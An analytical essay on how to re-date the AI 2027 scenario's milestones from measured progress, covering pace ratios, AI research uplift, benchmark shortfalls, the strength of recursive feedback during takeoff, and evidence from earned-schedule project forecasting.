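A score can also depend on which version of the forecast it is measured against. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as it does in a central run of the group's April 2025 model, chosen from the runs in which the superhuman coder (SC) arrives in March 2027. But the graph the group originally shared contained an error, and the same time horizons grew only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on that graph. The first ratio puts coding automation in early December 2026, and the second puts it almost a year later, in late November 2027 (arithmetic).

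For judging the forecast as published, 0.66 is the right figure because it comes from the curve readers saw. For redrawing the scenario's dates, 1.04 seems better because it comes from a model run that actually leads to the scenario's coding milestone. The AI Futures Project added that a forecast made in April 2025 with its newer model would have scored between the two.

The models' predictions differ much more for the end of 2026. If AI progresses at the scenario's speed, the old model predicts an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks (roughly 120 hours) by then, while a hand-made run of the newer model predicts about a working year (roughly 2,000 hours). The gap is about four doublings. At four months per doubling, a three-week horizon in December 2026 would therefore be on schedule under the old model but about 16 months behind under the newer one.

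### Uplift and the baseline error

Newman objected on Second Thoughts that the 65% average hid the most important result. He argued that AI 2027 depends above all on how much AI speeds up its own development, which had scored only 17%. He thought the average mostly reflected measures like benchmark scores and datacentre construction, which are less directly related to what AI can do in the real world.

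Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the 17% came mainly from a baseline error, a mistake about where things stood when they made the forecast. They had set their estimate of uplift in early 2025 before METR published a trial in which experienced open-source developers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI. The group then lowered its estimate for early 2025. By the end of the year, it thought uplift had reached about the level it had originally assumed for the start. Kokotajlo described the result as a line with about the expected slope that was lower throughout. (Lifland wrote that the pace was "17% slower" than predicted, but he seems to have meant 17% of the predicted pace.)

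For example, suppose the forecast had uplift rising from 1.30 to 1.60 between April and December 2025, and the revised estimates have it rising from 1.10 to 1.35. Uplift rose by 0.25 instead of 0.30, which is 83% of the forecast pace. But if the forecaster keeps the old starting value of 1.30, uplift appears to have risen by only 0.05, or 17% of the forecast pace.

Neither ratio gives a sensible date alone. Stretching the timeline from publication at 83% of the forecast pace puts coding automation in early May 2027, which ignores that the world started behind the forecast. Stretching it at 17% gives late 2035, which treats a single mistake about the starting point as permanently slow progress. Correcting the start and the pace separately is better. The forecast line rises by 0.10 every three months, so a true starting value of 1.10 was six months behind. That put coding automation 27 scenario-months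 away at publication instead of 21. At 83% of the forecast pace, those 27 months take 32.4 months, which gives mid-December 2027 (all arithmetic).

This calculation assumes that uplift rises in a straight line, and the choice of scale matters here too. In August the AI Futures Project assumed instead that coding uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. In the example, that quantity doubles in the forecast, from 0.30 to 0.60, but grows 3.5-fold in the revised estimates, from 0.10 to 0.35. That is 1.8 doublings, so on this scale progress was 1.8 times as fast as forecast, though it started much further behind. The answer is extremely sensitive to the starting value. If AI tools really slowed developers down in early 2025, uplift minus 1 was negative, and no number of doublings would make it positive.

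The group's reply addresses the impression that AI's contribution to research was growing at a sixth of the expected rate, and Newman corrected his post. The reply doesn't address his point about weights. The group accepts that the lower starting level is a real way the world is behind schedule. Research uplift is also much closer to the cause of takeoff than OpenAI's valuation, so there is a good case for giving it more weight than the other measures.

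The case against using it is that nobody can measure it well. Lifland called the group's figure an educated guess. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff reported a median coding uplift of 2, but says this implies a much smaller uplift for AI research as a whole. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post noted that the speedups reported in the documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%. Because this measure is so important and so uncertain, it seems more useful to give the date it implies separately than to include it in an average.

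Kokotajlo also disagreed that the other measures are weak evidence of real-world ability. He argued that companies' revenue had overtaken the forecast and that customers pay for useful work. Newman agreed that revenue deserved a lot of attention. He put OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at around $60 billion, which he thought was astonishingly high for such a young technology but low for AI as capable as the benchmarks suggested.

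### Whether benchmark misses should move the dates

AI 2027 wasn't the only forecast that was too high for SWE-bench Verified. AI Digest ran a survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress in 2025, and Epoch AI reviewed it in a post written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The respondents mostly shared AI 2027's outlook, and half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. The values in the last column of the table are calculated.

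| Measure | When people forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome | Progress ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.56 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld (basic computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.04 |
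| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.27 |

SWE-bench is the only one of the five benchmarks on which AI fell short of expectations. Its ratio is 0.56, so a forecaster who used it alone would conclude that AI was moving at about half the expected pace. A forecaster who used the median of all five, 1.06, would conclude that AI was slightly ahead. The 0.56 may be too low, because some respondents saw an older starting score of 55%, which gives a ratio of 0.78.

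Epoch AI doesn't think the SWE-bench result should much change the views of forecasters as a group. It considers them broadly right to have expected that companies would train models specifically for this test and that scores would climb quickly once they were high. It also found that all the models it had tested could together solve only 87% of the problems, so forecasts of 85% or 88% were close to the practical ceiling. Revenue was the bigger surprise, judging by the uncertainty respondents stated in advance. Only 58% of their 80% intervals for revenue included the actual figure, compared with 87% for SWE-bench.

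A linear stretch does not account for how surprising a result is. Stretching AI 2027's timeline using only its SWE-bench ratio of 0.19 would move its date for coding automation to 2034 (arithmetic), although the shortfall was about ten percentage points on one test.

Benchmark results may also be weak evidence about the milestones, even when they match the forecast. RE-Bench is supposed to track the automation of AI research, but Epoch AI points out that its tasks are tidy and give quick feedback. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the 2025 benchmarks about as accurately as people who expected such machines later, and the small difference wasn't statistically significant. So a year of benchmark results did little to show which group was right about the milestone.

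Lifland and Ege Erdil, for example, have very different timelines, and Epoch AI attributes much of the difference to how closely each thinks benchmarks track progress toward human-level AI. A large and consistent shortfall across many benchmarks should delay the milestones if Lifland is right, but if Erdil is right, the dates should hardly move whether AI beats the benchmark forecasts or misses them.

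## Whether progress before takeoff predicts the length of takeoff

A linear stretch applies the pace measured before takeoff to takeoff itself, but Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, did not think an on-time start would determine how long takeoff lasts. Even assuming that the superhuman coder (SC) arrived on schedule in March 2027, they gave an 80% interval for superintelligence that ran from June 2027 to after 2100. They therefore considered a pace ratio of 1 until March 2027 compatible with a takeoff of three months or of more than seventy years.

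### When a stretch is exact

It might seem that a stretch must fail once AI speeds up its own development, because progress no longer follows a steady trend. But acceleration alone does no harm. Let x be the level of progress and t the time since the start date, and suppose that

dx/dt = r · v · f(x)

Here v is the speed at which people would advance without AI, f(x) is the factor by which AI at level x multiplies that speed, and r is the pace ratio, which is 1 in the scenario. If r and v are constant, we can replace the calendar with a slower clock, τ = r·t. Progress on that clock follows

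dx/dτ = v · f(x)

which is the scenario's own equation. Every milestone therefore arrives at the scenario's time on the slow clock, so one that takes T months in the scenario takes T / r calendar months. This works for any f, even one that makes progress explode.

The condition is still hard to meet, because the same r has to apply before and after coding automation, and AI at each level has to help exactly as much as the scenario's authors assumed.

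The substitution also fails if an input follows the calendar, so that v depends on t. Companies keep buying chips and hiring even when a milestone is late. When the slower world reaches a given level of x, it has the chips and staff of that later date, so rescaling time no longer makes the two timelines match.

A stretch can date a milestone too late or too early. Suppose a milestone is two years away in the scenario and r is 0.65, so a stretch puts it 3.1 years away. If the input doubles every year, the milestone actually takes 2.5 years, because there is much more input by the end. If the input shrinks by a quarter every year, it takes 3.9 years. The result is the same whatever f is.

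Slower AI progress before takeoff could make takeoff longer or shorter. Slower growth in computing power lengthens takeoff in the AI Futures Project's recomputed window, but Kokotajlo suspects that a larger stock of chips could make a late takeoff very fast.

Some of the growth in chips depends on AI progress rather than the calendar. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that more capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data. That part of the growth comes later when milestones come later, so stretching the forecast's dates handles it correctly. But they also note that AI companies finance most of their spending with outside investment, which depends on what investors expect.

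### A toy example

The numbers below are invented, except for the scenario's dates. Suppose reaching the Automated Coder (AC) takes 21 units of progress from April 2025, at one unit a month. Reaching superintelligence then takes another 60 units, at an average of five a month because AI is now helping. The total is 33 months. The table shows what happens when different parts of this forecast are wrong.

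| What happens | Months to AC | Months of takeoff | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to plan | 21 | 12 | January 2028 |
| Everything runs at 0.65 | 32.3 | 18.5 | June 2029 |
| Slow approach, takeoff at the planned speed | 32.3 | 12 | December 2028 |
| Approach on schedule, feedback half as strong | 21 | 24 | January 2029 |

A forecaster who measures the pace until AC and stretches the remaining timeline to match is right only if everything runs at 0.65 of the forecast pace. If only the approach to AC is slow, she also measures 0.65 and predicts superintelligence in June 2029, which is six months too late. If only the feedback is weak, she measures 1.0 until AC and predicts January 2028, which is a year too early. The last two cases reach superintelligence within a month of each other, despite very different paces before AC.

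Both mistakes could happen in practice. Progress before takeoff might be slow because AI tools were less useful in early 2025 than the forecasters believed, which needn't make a later AI any worse at research. Feedback could be weak during takeoff because of an obstacle that doesn't affect coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 30% chance that getting from the superhuman coder (SC) to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would be a scientific problem and not just an engineering one. For example, a research scientist may need to learn from very little data, while a good research engineer may not.

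The toy example understates how much the length of takeoff depends on feedback. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimates, people working without AI's help would need four years to get from a superhuman coder (SC) to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), another 19 to reach an AI vastly better than the best researchers, and another 95 to reach superintelligence, or 118 years in total. AI would speed up algorithmic progress 5-fold at the start and 2,000-fold at the end. These estimates imply that the 118 years would shrink to about ten months if the speedup rises smoothly between the milestones, but to almost 24 years if it stays at 5. Progress at 65% of the forecast pace would stretch the ten months only to 16, so the pace ratio matters far less here than whether AI keeps getting better at improving AI.

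Lifland told AXRP that these estimates influenced the spacing of the scenario's milestones, but that the authors made few changes because of the rewriting involved. The spacing therefore only roughly reflects what they believed about feedback.

### What early data can show about feedback

Critics of AI 2027 object that it joins two different stories, one in which AI improves along familiar trends until early 2027 and another in which it then advances much faster and takes over most office work. They argue that the first can come true without making the second any more likely, so accurate predictions for 2025 and 2026 don't support the dates that follow.

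In the scenario, AI is already speeding up algorithmic research 1.5-fold in early 2026 and the speedup grows from there, so there is no sudden break of quite this kind. But the growth does become much faster. The amount by which the speedup exceeds 1 doubles about every six months between early 2026 and January 2027, then about every ten weeks until June. If the 2026 trend continued, the speedup would reach 2,000-fold around late 2031, roughly four years after the scenario's superintelligence (arithmetic). Those four years come from the scenario's assumptions about feedback, which nobody can check by grading the predictions for 2025.

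The overall pace of progress is weak evidence about feedback early on because AI is still contributing little. In early 2026, the scenario's uplift of 1.5 applies to only about half of AI progress, so total progress is 1.25 times as fast as it would be without AI. If AI contributed half as much, total progress would be 1.125 times as fast, a pace ratio of 0.90. At the scenario's June 2027 stage, halving AI's contribution would cut total progress from 5.5 to 3.25 times its speed without AI, a ratio of 0.59 by the same arithmetic. The ten-point shortfall in early 2026 would be easy to miss within the August range of 70–90%, and it could have other causes.

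Some critics go further and say that people who expect an intelligence explosion and people who don't will predict much the same events until AI is extremely capable. Lifland disagrees. He expects a good deal of evidence before then, but thinks people will have to interpret it carefully and run experiments to get more. He worries that many won't change their minds because there may be no obvious, conclusive evidence.

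The most direct evidence would be a good series of uplift measurements. A reader of the February grading called uplift "pretty load bearing for takeoff timelines", and AI Futures Project replied that it wished it had better estimates. Even perfect measurements of coding uplift would be incomplete evidence, because takeoff depends increasingly on research taste. Kokotajlo guessed in December 2025 that taste would be improving significantly by the time AI sped up coding 10-fold or 100-fold. He felt somewhat better about that guess than about matching taste to a time horizon.

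There are also reasons to think early progress does predict the length of takeoff to some extent. Kokotajlo and Lifland argued that most obstacles that would prevent a SAR in 2027 would prevent an SC too. If so, an SC that arrives on time is evidence that those obstacles aren't there. For instance, a shortage of computing power for experiments would slow progress both before and during takeoff.

The AI Futures Model has the same tendency. According to AI Futures Project, about 35% of the simulations that reach SC in 2027 have stronger feedback than the 2025 takeoff model, about twice the 17% among all simulations. This link is partly built in, because the group assumed that if AI gets better at coding quickly, it probably gets better at research taste quickly too. The model's output therefore isn't independent evidence that the two go together.

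When the group raised its estimate of the pace ratio to 75% in August 2026, it didn't treat the ratio as evidence about takeoff. It changed its takeoff forecasts for separate reasons, including the time needed for training runs and early results on research taste. That seems right for anyone who has such evidence. Someone with only a pace ratio can still use it to date AC, but should give a much wider range for superintelligence.

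### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham and eight other economists tried to estimate the strength of the feedback from existing data in September 2026. They asked whether AI progress would keep speeding up even if companies added no more chips or people, which they call *self-sustaining acceleration*. An improvement in algorithms makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort improves the algorithms again. The process sustains itself if

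return to research × extra effort per unit of capability × extra capability per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

Each term is an *elasticity*, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. If their product is below 1, each round of improvement leads to a smaller one and the acceleration fades. If it is above 1, each round leads to a larger one.

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been tripling every year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and took the third term to be about 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index (arithmetic). They had almost no evidence for the middle term, so they calculated how large it would need to be:

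1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

The feedback therefore sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it wasn't clear that AI helped engineers at all. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting a 4-fold uplift. That is growth of about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is roughly 4. The feedback was therefore a little over half as strong as the threshold required. Uplift would have had to reach about 9-fold to meet it (calculated).

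The true figure could well have been lower than 9%. The economists think engineers overestimate their uplift, and a given speedup for engineers speeds up research as a whole by less. The 4-fold figure also comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview.

But their conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. The estimates they list range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to 10-fold, partly because some cover only the first stage of training and others cover all of it. The table repeats their calculation with every estimate except the one for small models, assuming that research inputs still triple every year. The last three columns are arithmetic, except for the 15% threshold and the return of 1.

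| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Threshold per index point | Would 9% be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% | no |
| 3-fold (the economists' choice) | 1.0 | 15% | no |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% | no |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | yes |

With the highest estimate, the feedback was already strong enough to sustain itself. The economists' choice is reasonable, but a forecaster shouldn't rely on which side of the threshold the result falls. In a METR (2026) note about the paper, two of its economists called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

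The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the recent figure may differ. The AI Futures Project's August update cites surveys in which Anthropic staff reported an uplift of 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, about seven months later, an uplift of 4 with Mythos Preview. If the index rose at its usual 15 points a year, uplift grew by 14% per point, just short of the threshold. But Mythos Preview was well above the usual trend. The group corrects for this by treating the seven months as about a year of normal progress, which lowers the figure to 8% (arithmetic). The two surveys also covered different groups of staff and used different kinds of average.

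Cunningham and colleagues expect the return on each point to be rising. They note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and that OpenAI reported a 100-fold increase over six months in the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding. If the return is rising, forecasters who use the average return would make the same mistake as those who lengthen takeoff to match the early pace of progress, because both would assume that AI will help in future only as much as it has so far.

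### Temporary acceleration

A rising return might not last. Cunningham and colleagues describe *growth spurts*, in which AI quickly improves one part of the process until another part limits overall progress. Suppose training a model has two steps that use the same amount of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient makes the whole process about 1.8 times as efficient, and no further improvement to that step can make the process more than twice as efficient. A forecaster watching the first few months would see rapid acceleration and might predict a short takeoff just before progress slowed.

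Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that help pick apples but take only the low-hanging fruit. METR found a similar pattern when it had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but spending more than a few thousand dollars on a run achieved little. Human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated cost of about $2,500 per 1% of extra speed. The agents' results come from a single run on one task, so they are weak evidence about what better agents would do with a whole company's research.

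Feedback that can't sustain itself can still speed up progress a lot. At the strength implied by the 9% figure, each 1% improvement in algorithms eventually leads to a further 0.56%, which leads to a further 0.32%, and so on. If companies keep adding research inputs at a steady rate, these gains add up to algorithms improving about 2.3 times as fast as they would without the feedback. METR's November estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate is therefore compatible with feedback too weak to sustain itself, so we can't infer from it whether takeoff would continue without more chips.

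If the feedback stays below the threshold, the length of takeoff depends on how fast companies add chips and people, so re-projecting the dates requires predicting those inputs for the years when takeoff would happen. If the feedback is well above the threshold, AI could drive most of the takeoff with the chips companies already have, and the strength of the feedback matters more than the growth of inputs.

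Takeoff could also last longer because its start and end require different capabilities. The economists distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which are useful in the wider economy. AI might become extremely good at tasks with answers that a computer can check, including much of AI research, while improving slowly at messier work. This partly answers the critics who say that AI can't yet handle the tedious parts of most jobs, because AI doesn't need to do those jobs to accelerate AI research. But superintelligence has to cover the messier work too, so if only narrow capabilities accelerate, a SAR could arrive on the scenario's schedule and superintelligence could come years later.

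## Whether a measured pace lasts: evidence from projects and from AI forecasts

Even the date for coding automation, which comes before takeoff, depends on how long the measured pace lasts. AI forecasters have had little chance to test how long a pace lasts, because few publish dated scenarios and grade them more than once. Project managers use the same formula to predict when a late project will finish, and researchers have checked those predictions against real projects and thousands of simulated ones.

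### Earned schedule

Many project managers track progress by *earned value*. The plan gives each task a budget, and the team earns that amount by doing the task. Dividing the value earned so far by the value planned for that date measures the team's pace, but this measure fails near the end of a project. In *Schedule is different*, Dantas (2022) introduces a 2003 paper by Walt Lipke and explains that a project that finishes late still ends with a ratio of 1, because the value earned and the value planned both equal the whole budget by then.

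Lipke's alternative, *earned schedule*, measures progress in time. The manager looks up when the team was scheduled to reach the value it has earned so far. Suppose that five months into a project planned to take 12, the team has done the work planned for the first four. Its earned schedule is four months, and its schedule performance index is 4 / 5 = 0.8. If that pace continues, the project will take 12 / 0.8 = 15 months.

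This formula is a linear stretch with the project's first day as t0. The index is the pace ratio, r, and the earned schedule is the scenario position, counted from the start of the plan. Managers also use a second formula, which assumes that the remaining work will go to plan. Five months have passed and eight months of planned work are left, so this formula gives a total of 5 + 8 = 13 months. It is a shift, because the delay stays at one month.

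The example also shows that the older ratio understates a delay near the end of a project. Suppose the project takes 15 months at a steady pace and the plan spreads the budget evenly. After 14 months, the team has earned 93% of the budget, but the plan called for 100%. The older ratio has risen to 0.93, while the earned schedule is 11.2 months and the index is still 0.8. Someone grading an AI forecast makes the same mistake by waiting until a late prediction comes true and then scoring it as 1.

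Researchers have tested earned schedule most in construction, but it has also done better than the older measures outside it. Crumrine, Ritschel and colleagues, in *Earned Schedule 10 Years Later Analyzing Military Programs*, found that it gave more timely and accurate predictions than those measures for American weapons programmes.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Vandevoorde and Vanhoucke (2006), in *A comparison of different project duration forecasting methods using earned value metrics*, accepted an earlier claim that all the usual formulas are exact if the plan earns value at an even rate. But the two formulas above give 13 and 15 months for the same project, so each can be exact only if the project then behaves as that formula assumes. Which assumption is usually right remains an open question.

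The best evidence comes from a collection of 51 real projects, mostly in construction. *Empirical Evaluation of Earned Value Management Forecasting Accuracy for Time and Cost* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2015) used it to compare nine ways of predicting a project's duration. Only 23 of the projects had progress records, so the study also simulated all 51. It ran each project 100 times with random task durations, typically between 80% and 120% of the most likely value, and made a forecast at 20 points in each run.

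In a later paper, *Project regularity*, Batselier and Vanhoucke separated *regular* projects, whose plans earn value fairly evenly, from those whose plans have long flat stretches or sudden jumps. The table gives the average error of the three earned schedule formulas as a percentage of the project's actual duration.

| What the forecast assumes | Real, regular | Real, irregular | Simulated, regular | Simulated, irregular |
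|---|---|---|---|---|
| The remaining work goes to plan (a shift) | 8.2% | 8.8% | 11.6% | 16.9% |
| The past pace continues (a stretch) | 15.0% | 18.5% | 16.5% | 24.1% |
| Past pace and past cost performance both continue | 23.2% | 18.7% | 16.9% | 24.4% |

The shift was more accurate in every column, and in the real projects its errors were about half as large. For a 15-month project, an error of 8.2% is about five weeks and one of 15% is more than two months. The shift also did better in other comparisons. In *Stability and accuracy of deterministic project duration forecasting methods*, Barrientos-Orellana, Ballesteros-Pérez and colleagues (2022) tested 27 formulas on 4,100 simulated projects, and the best was a variant of the shift.

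This counts against stretching AI 2027's timeline by a constant ratio, but it has at least three possible explanations, and not all of them apply to AI.

The first is noise. If the manager in the example underestimates the team's progress by half a month after one month, she records an earned schedule of 0.3 months instead of 0.8, and the stretch gives 40 months instead of 15. The same mistake after ten months changes the prediction only from 15 months to 16. With a shift, the mistake adds half a month whenever she makes it. Noise affects AI forecasts in the same way, which is a reason to distrust a ratio measured in the first few months.

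The second is that managers measure progress partly so that they can add staff or reorganise the work when a project falls behind. If this succeeds, the pace returns to the plan. Nobody is trying to keep the world on AI 2027's schedule. AI companies are trying to go fast, but they would do that whether or not events were running behind the scenario.

Third, if the simulations draw each task's duration independently, delays on the first ten tasks carry no information about the next ten, so a formula that projects the delay forward is bound to do worse. In AI, however, a shortage of chips or a mistaken view of how useful AI is would probably affect both 2026 and 2027.

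However, *Analysis of the Earned Schedule Forecasting Accuracy* found that in eight real construction projects, the shift began to lose accuracy and the stretch began to gain it once a project was late. Eight projects is a small sample, but AI 2027 was running late at both gradings, so these results may be a closer comparison than an average over early and late projects.

### Uneven plans and parallel tasks

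The scenario is extremely uneven, with most of its progress in the last few months. Unevenness does little harm when forecasters measure progress in time. In real projects, the main pace-based formula had an average error of 19.0% for regular plans and 39.7% for irregular ones when it used the older, cost-based ratio. With earned schedule, which measures progress in time, the errors were 15.0% and 18.5%. Batselier and Vanhoucke explain that a slightly late project can miss a big jump in planned value, which makes it look far behind in money although it is only a little behind in time. A slightly late scenario can likewise look far behind in benchmark scores or company valuations.

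The last row of the table shows that combining pace with cost performance made the forecasts much worse for regular real projects and no better for the others. Batselier and Vanhoucke suspect that cost performance isn't a good guide to timing. This is also relevant to AI forecasts, because public attention to AI, like cost performance, may be worth grading but not belong in a calculation of dates.

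Forecasts also tend to be more accurate when tasks run in series, each waiting for the one before, than when they run in parallel. Vanhoucke and Vandevoorde (2007), in *A simulation and evaluation of earned value metrics*, found this in simulations, and the later study of real projects supported it. Among real projects with regular plans, the error averaged over all nine methods was 22.5% for the most parallel group and 11.9% for the most serial. The simulated figures were similar, at 24.1% and 11.8%. Real serial projects with mildly irregular plans were an exception, with an average error of 41.8%, but the study divided only 23 projects into these groups, so each group was very small. Barrientos-Orellana and colleagues also found that forecasts tended to be more accurate for serial projects in their much larger simulation.

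A likely reason is that a team with many parallel tasks can get ahead on work that isn't holding anything up. This raises its earned value without bringing the finish closer. AI progress looks more like the parallel case. Companies build datacentres, sell subscriptions and train models at the same time, and being early with one doesn't help much if another is holding up coding automation.

### When the ratio settles down

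Both formulas must eventually give the right answer, because by the end of a project no work remains and the estimate is just the time already spent. Managers need to know how early they can rely on the index. Barrientos-Orellana and colleagues report that later studies have consistently rejected an old rule of thumb that, for costs, the index is reliable from about 20% of the way through a project.

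By the end of 2025, the world had covered 28% of the scenario's time between publication and coding automation, and by the August 2026 grading it had covered 59%. The corresponding figures for superintelligence are 18% and 37% (all four percentages are calculated). So even if a project's pace does stabilize at 20% completion, the February ratio would have been a poor basis for dating the end of takeoff.

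Those shares also overstate progress, because they count a month of the scenario's 2027 as the same amount of work as a month of 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that 118 years of unaided human work would come after the superhuman coder. Measured in those years, the world had done about 1% of the total work by August 2026 (arithmetic).

The biggest difference from AI is probably that projects have a known scope. The large simulations of earned schedule assume that managers know all the tasks and their order beforehand, and they leave out unforeseeable events. Nobody has a list of the tasks between today's AI and superintelligence. AI that can code also speeds up the next stage of AI research, whereas finishing a building's foundations doesn't make the builders faster at the roof. The pace ratio can therefore rise quickly if AI helps more than the scenario assumed, or fall just as the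 scenario speeds up.

Some studies of projects call an index stable if it stays within 0.1 or 0.2 of its earlier value. By that standard, the pace was stable between the two gradings, even though it rose from 65% to 75%. That rise moved the stretched date for the end of takeoff almost seven months earlier.

### The first check on AI 2027

In early October 2025, the forum post *Checking in on AI-2027* judged the scenario to be about a month late, which allows a small test of the two formulas on the scenario itself.

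Even a single benchmark could give very different ratios. One commenter took the best SWE-bench Verified score at publication as 70% and the forecast as a rise of 15 points in five months. The score had risen 12 points in six months, which was two-thirds of the predicted pace. The same commenter then calculated that it had risen only 1.8 points in the four months since the release of Claude Sonnet 4 in May. At that rate, 85% would be almost seven months away and the pace would be below 0.4 of the forecast's.

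The low ratio was about right for that benchmark. Eight months later, a reader who had been tracking 53 of the scenario's claims wrote that AI had plausibly passed 85% about 10 to 12 months after the mid-2025 target, though companies ran the test differently, which made results hard to compare. That fits the commenter's linear projection of roughly late April 2026. But by August the AI Futures Project put the overall pace at 75%, so a ratio below 0.4 would have been far too low for the whole scenario.

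The next table shows how far behind the forecast the world would be by the August 2026 grading, as predicted by each formula from the delay known at two earlier dates. All the figures are calculated.

| Starting evidence | Delay at the time | Predicted by a shift | Predicted by a stretch | Measured in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of September 2025, if "August" means its beginning | 2 months | 2 months | 5.5 months | 4.1 months |
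| End of September 2025, if "August" means its end | 1 month | 1 month | 2.8 months | 4.1 months |
| End of 2025 (the February grading) | 3.2 months | 3.2 months | 5.8 months | 4.1 months |

The stretch was closer when applied to either reading of the September results, and the shift was closer when applied to the February grading. In two of the three rows, the average of the two formulas would have been closer than either. The table isn't enough to settle which formula is better, because it covers only one scenario and the first check used a couple of benchmarks while the gradings used many more measures. It does suggest that the delay was real in September and that it later grew more slowly than a constant ratio implied.

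Individual measures were less steady than the average. Revenue, for example, moved further ahead of the forecast. Todd notes that AI 2027 predicted the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Measured on a logarithmic scale from OpenAI's $5.5 billion at the end of 2024, revenue had grown at about 1.09 times the forecast pace by the end of 2025 and 1.28 times by September 2026 (arithmetic).

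The reader with the 53 claims raised a different problem. Cyber capabilities, government contracts and pressure on companies' security had arrived before some of the capabilities that were supposed to cause them. Stretching the timeline by a single ratio keeps the scenario's events in the same order, so it can't correct for this.

### Why a scenario might keep running late

Commenters on the same post suggested a reason why AI 2027 could slip steadily even if AI progress never slows. The authors wrote the scenario one stage at a time, often choosing what seemed most likely to happen next. A stage can take much longer than its most likely length but only a little less, because no stage can take less than zero time.

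For example, suppose each of three stages has a 50% chance of taking six months, a 20% chance of taking five and a 30% chance of taking ten. A scenario that uses the most likely length for each stage lasts 18 months. But the average length of a stage is seven months, so the three take 21 months on average, and the ratio of the scenario's length to the average is 0.86. The remaining stages are just as likely to overrun as the finished ones were, so a forecaster would be right to expect further delay.

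One of the scenario's authors replied that this describes only part of their method, and that they also adjusted the story to keep it plausible as a whole, for instance by including algorithmic breakthroughs that were each unlikely in any given month. Still, some of this bias probably remains, and it is the best argument for carrying at least part of a past delay forward.

### Whose forecasts were too slow

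Unusually, AI 2027 overestimated the pace of progress. Most of the forecasts Todd reviewed in October 2026, including his own, underestimated it. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better. The table gives some of the forecasts.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
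| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
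| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians haven't formally validated the result. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

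Todd's rule is that "six months" from an AI company leader means six to 18 months. The rule rests on only 18 months of evidence, so we can't tell from it whether leaders' longer-range claims slip by the same factor. A leader who is right about a product already in testing could still be badly wrong about superintelligence arriving in five years.

### Correcting one forecaster

A forecaster's past ratio is most useful if it reflects a lasting habit, such as always choosing the most optimistic plausible date. Todd's record shows how hard it is to find such a habit. When he joined a forecasting panel in August 2025, he predicted that FrontierMath scores would take 16 months to reach 32%. They passed 32% in about four months, so his pace ratio was at least 4. His forecast for time horizons seemed on track, for a ratio of about 1 (both ratios are calculated). Multiplying all his forecasts by the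 average of the two ratios would have made the time-horizon forecast worse.

He also reports that he had corrected two errors by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then became more accurate. Early in 2025, when nobody could tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue, he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score that rises from 2% to 4% in some period will rise from 10% to 20% in a period of the same length, but he had been expecting something more like 10% to 12%. Speeding up his later forecasts by the ratio measured on his earlier ones would have corrected the same errors twice.

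The same caution applies to AI 2027. The 75% ratio was measured against the dates it gave in April 2025. Its authors have since changed their model and medians in response to the evidence, so applying that ratio to their newer forecasts would make little sense.

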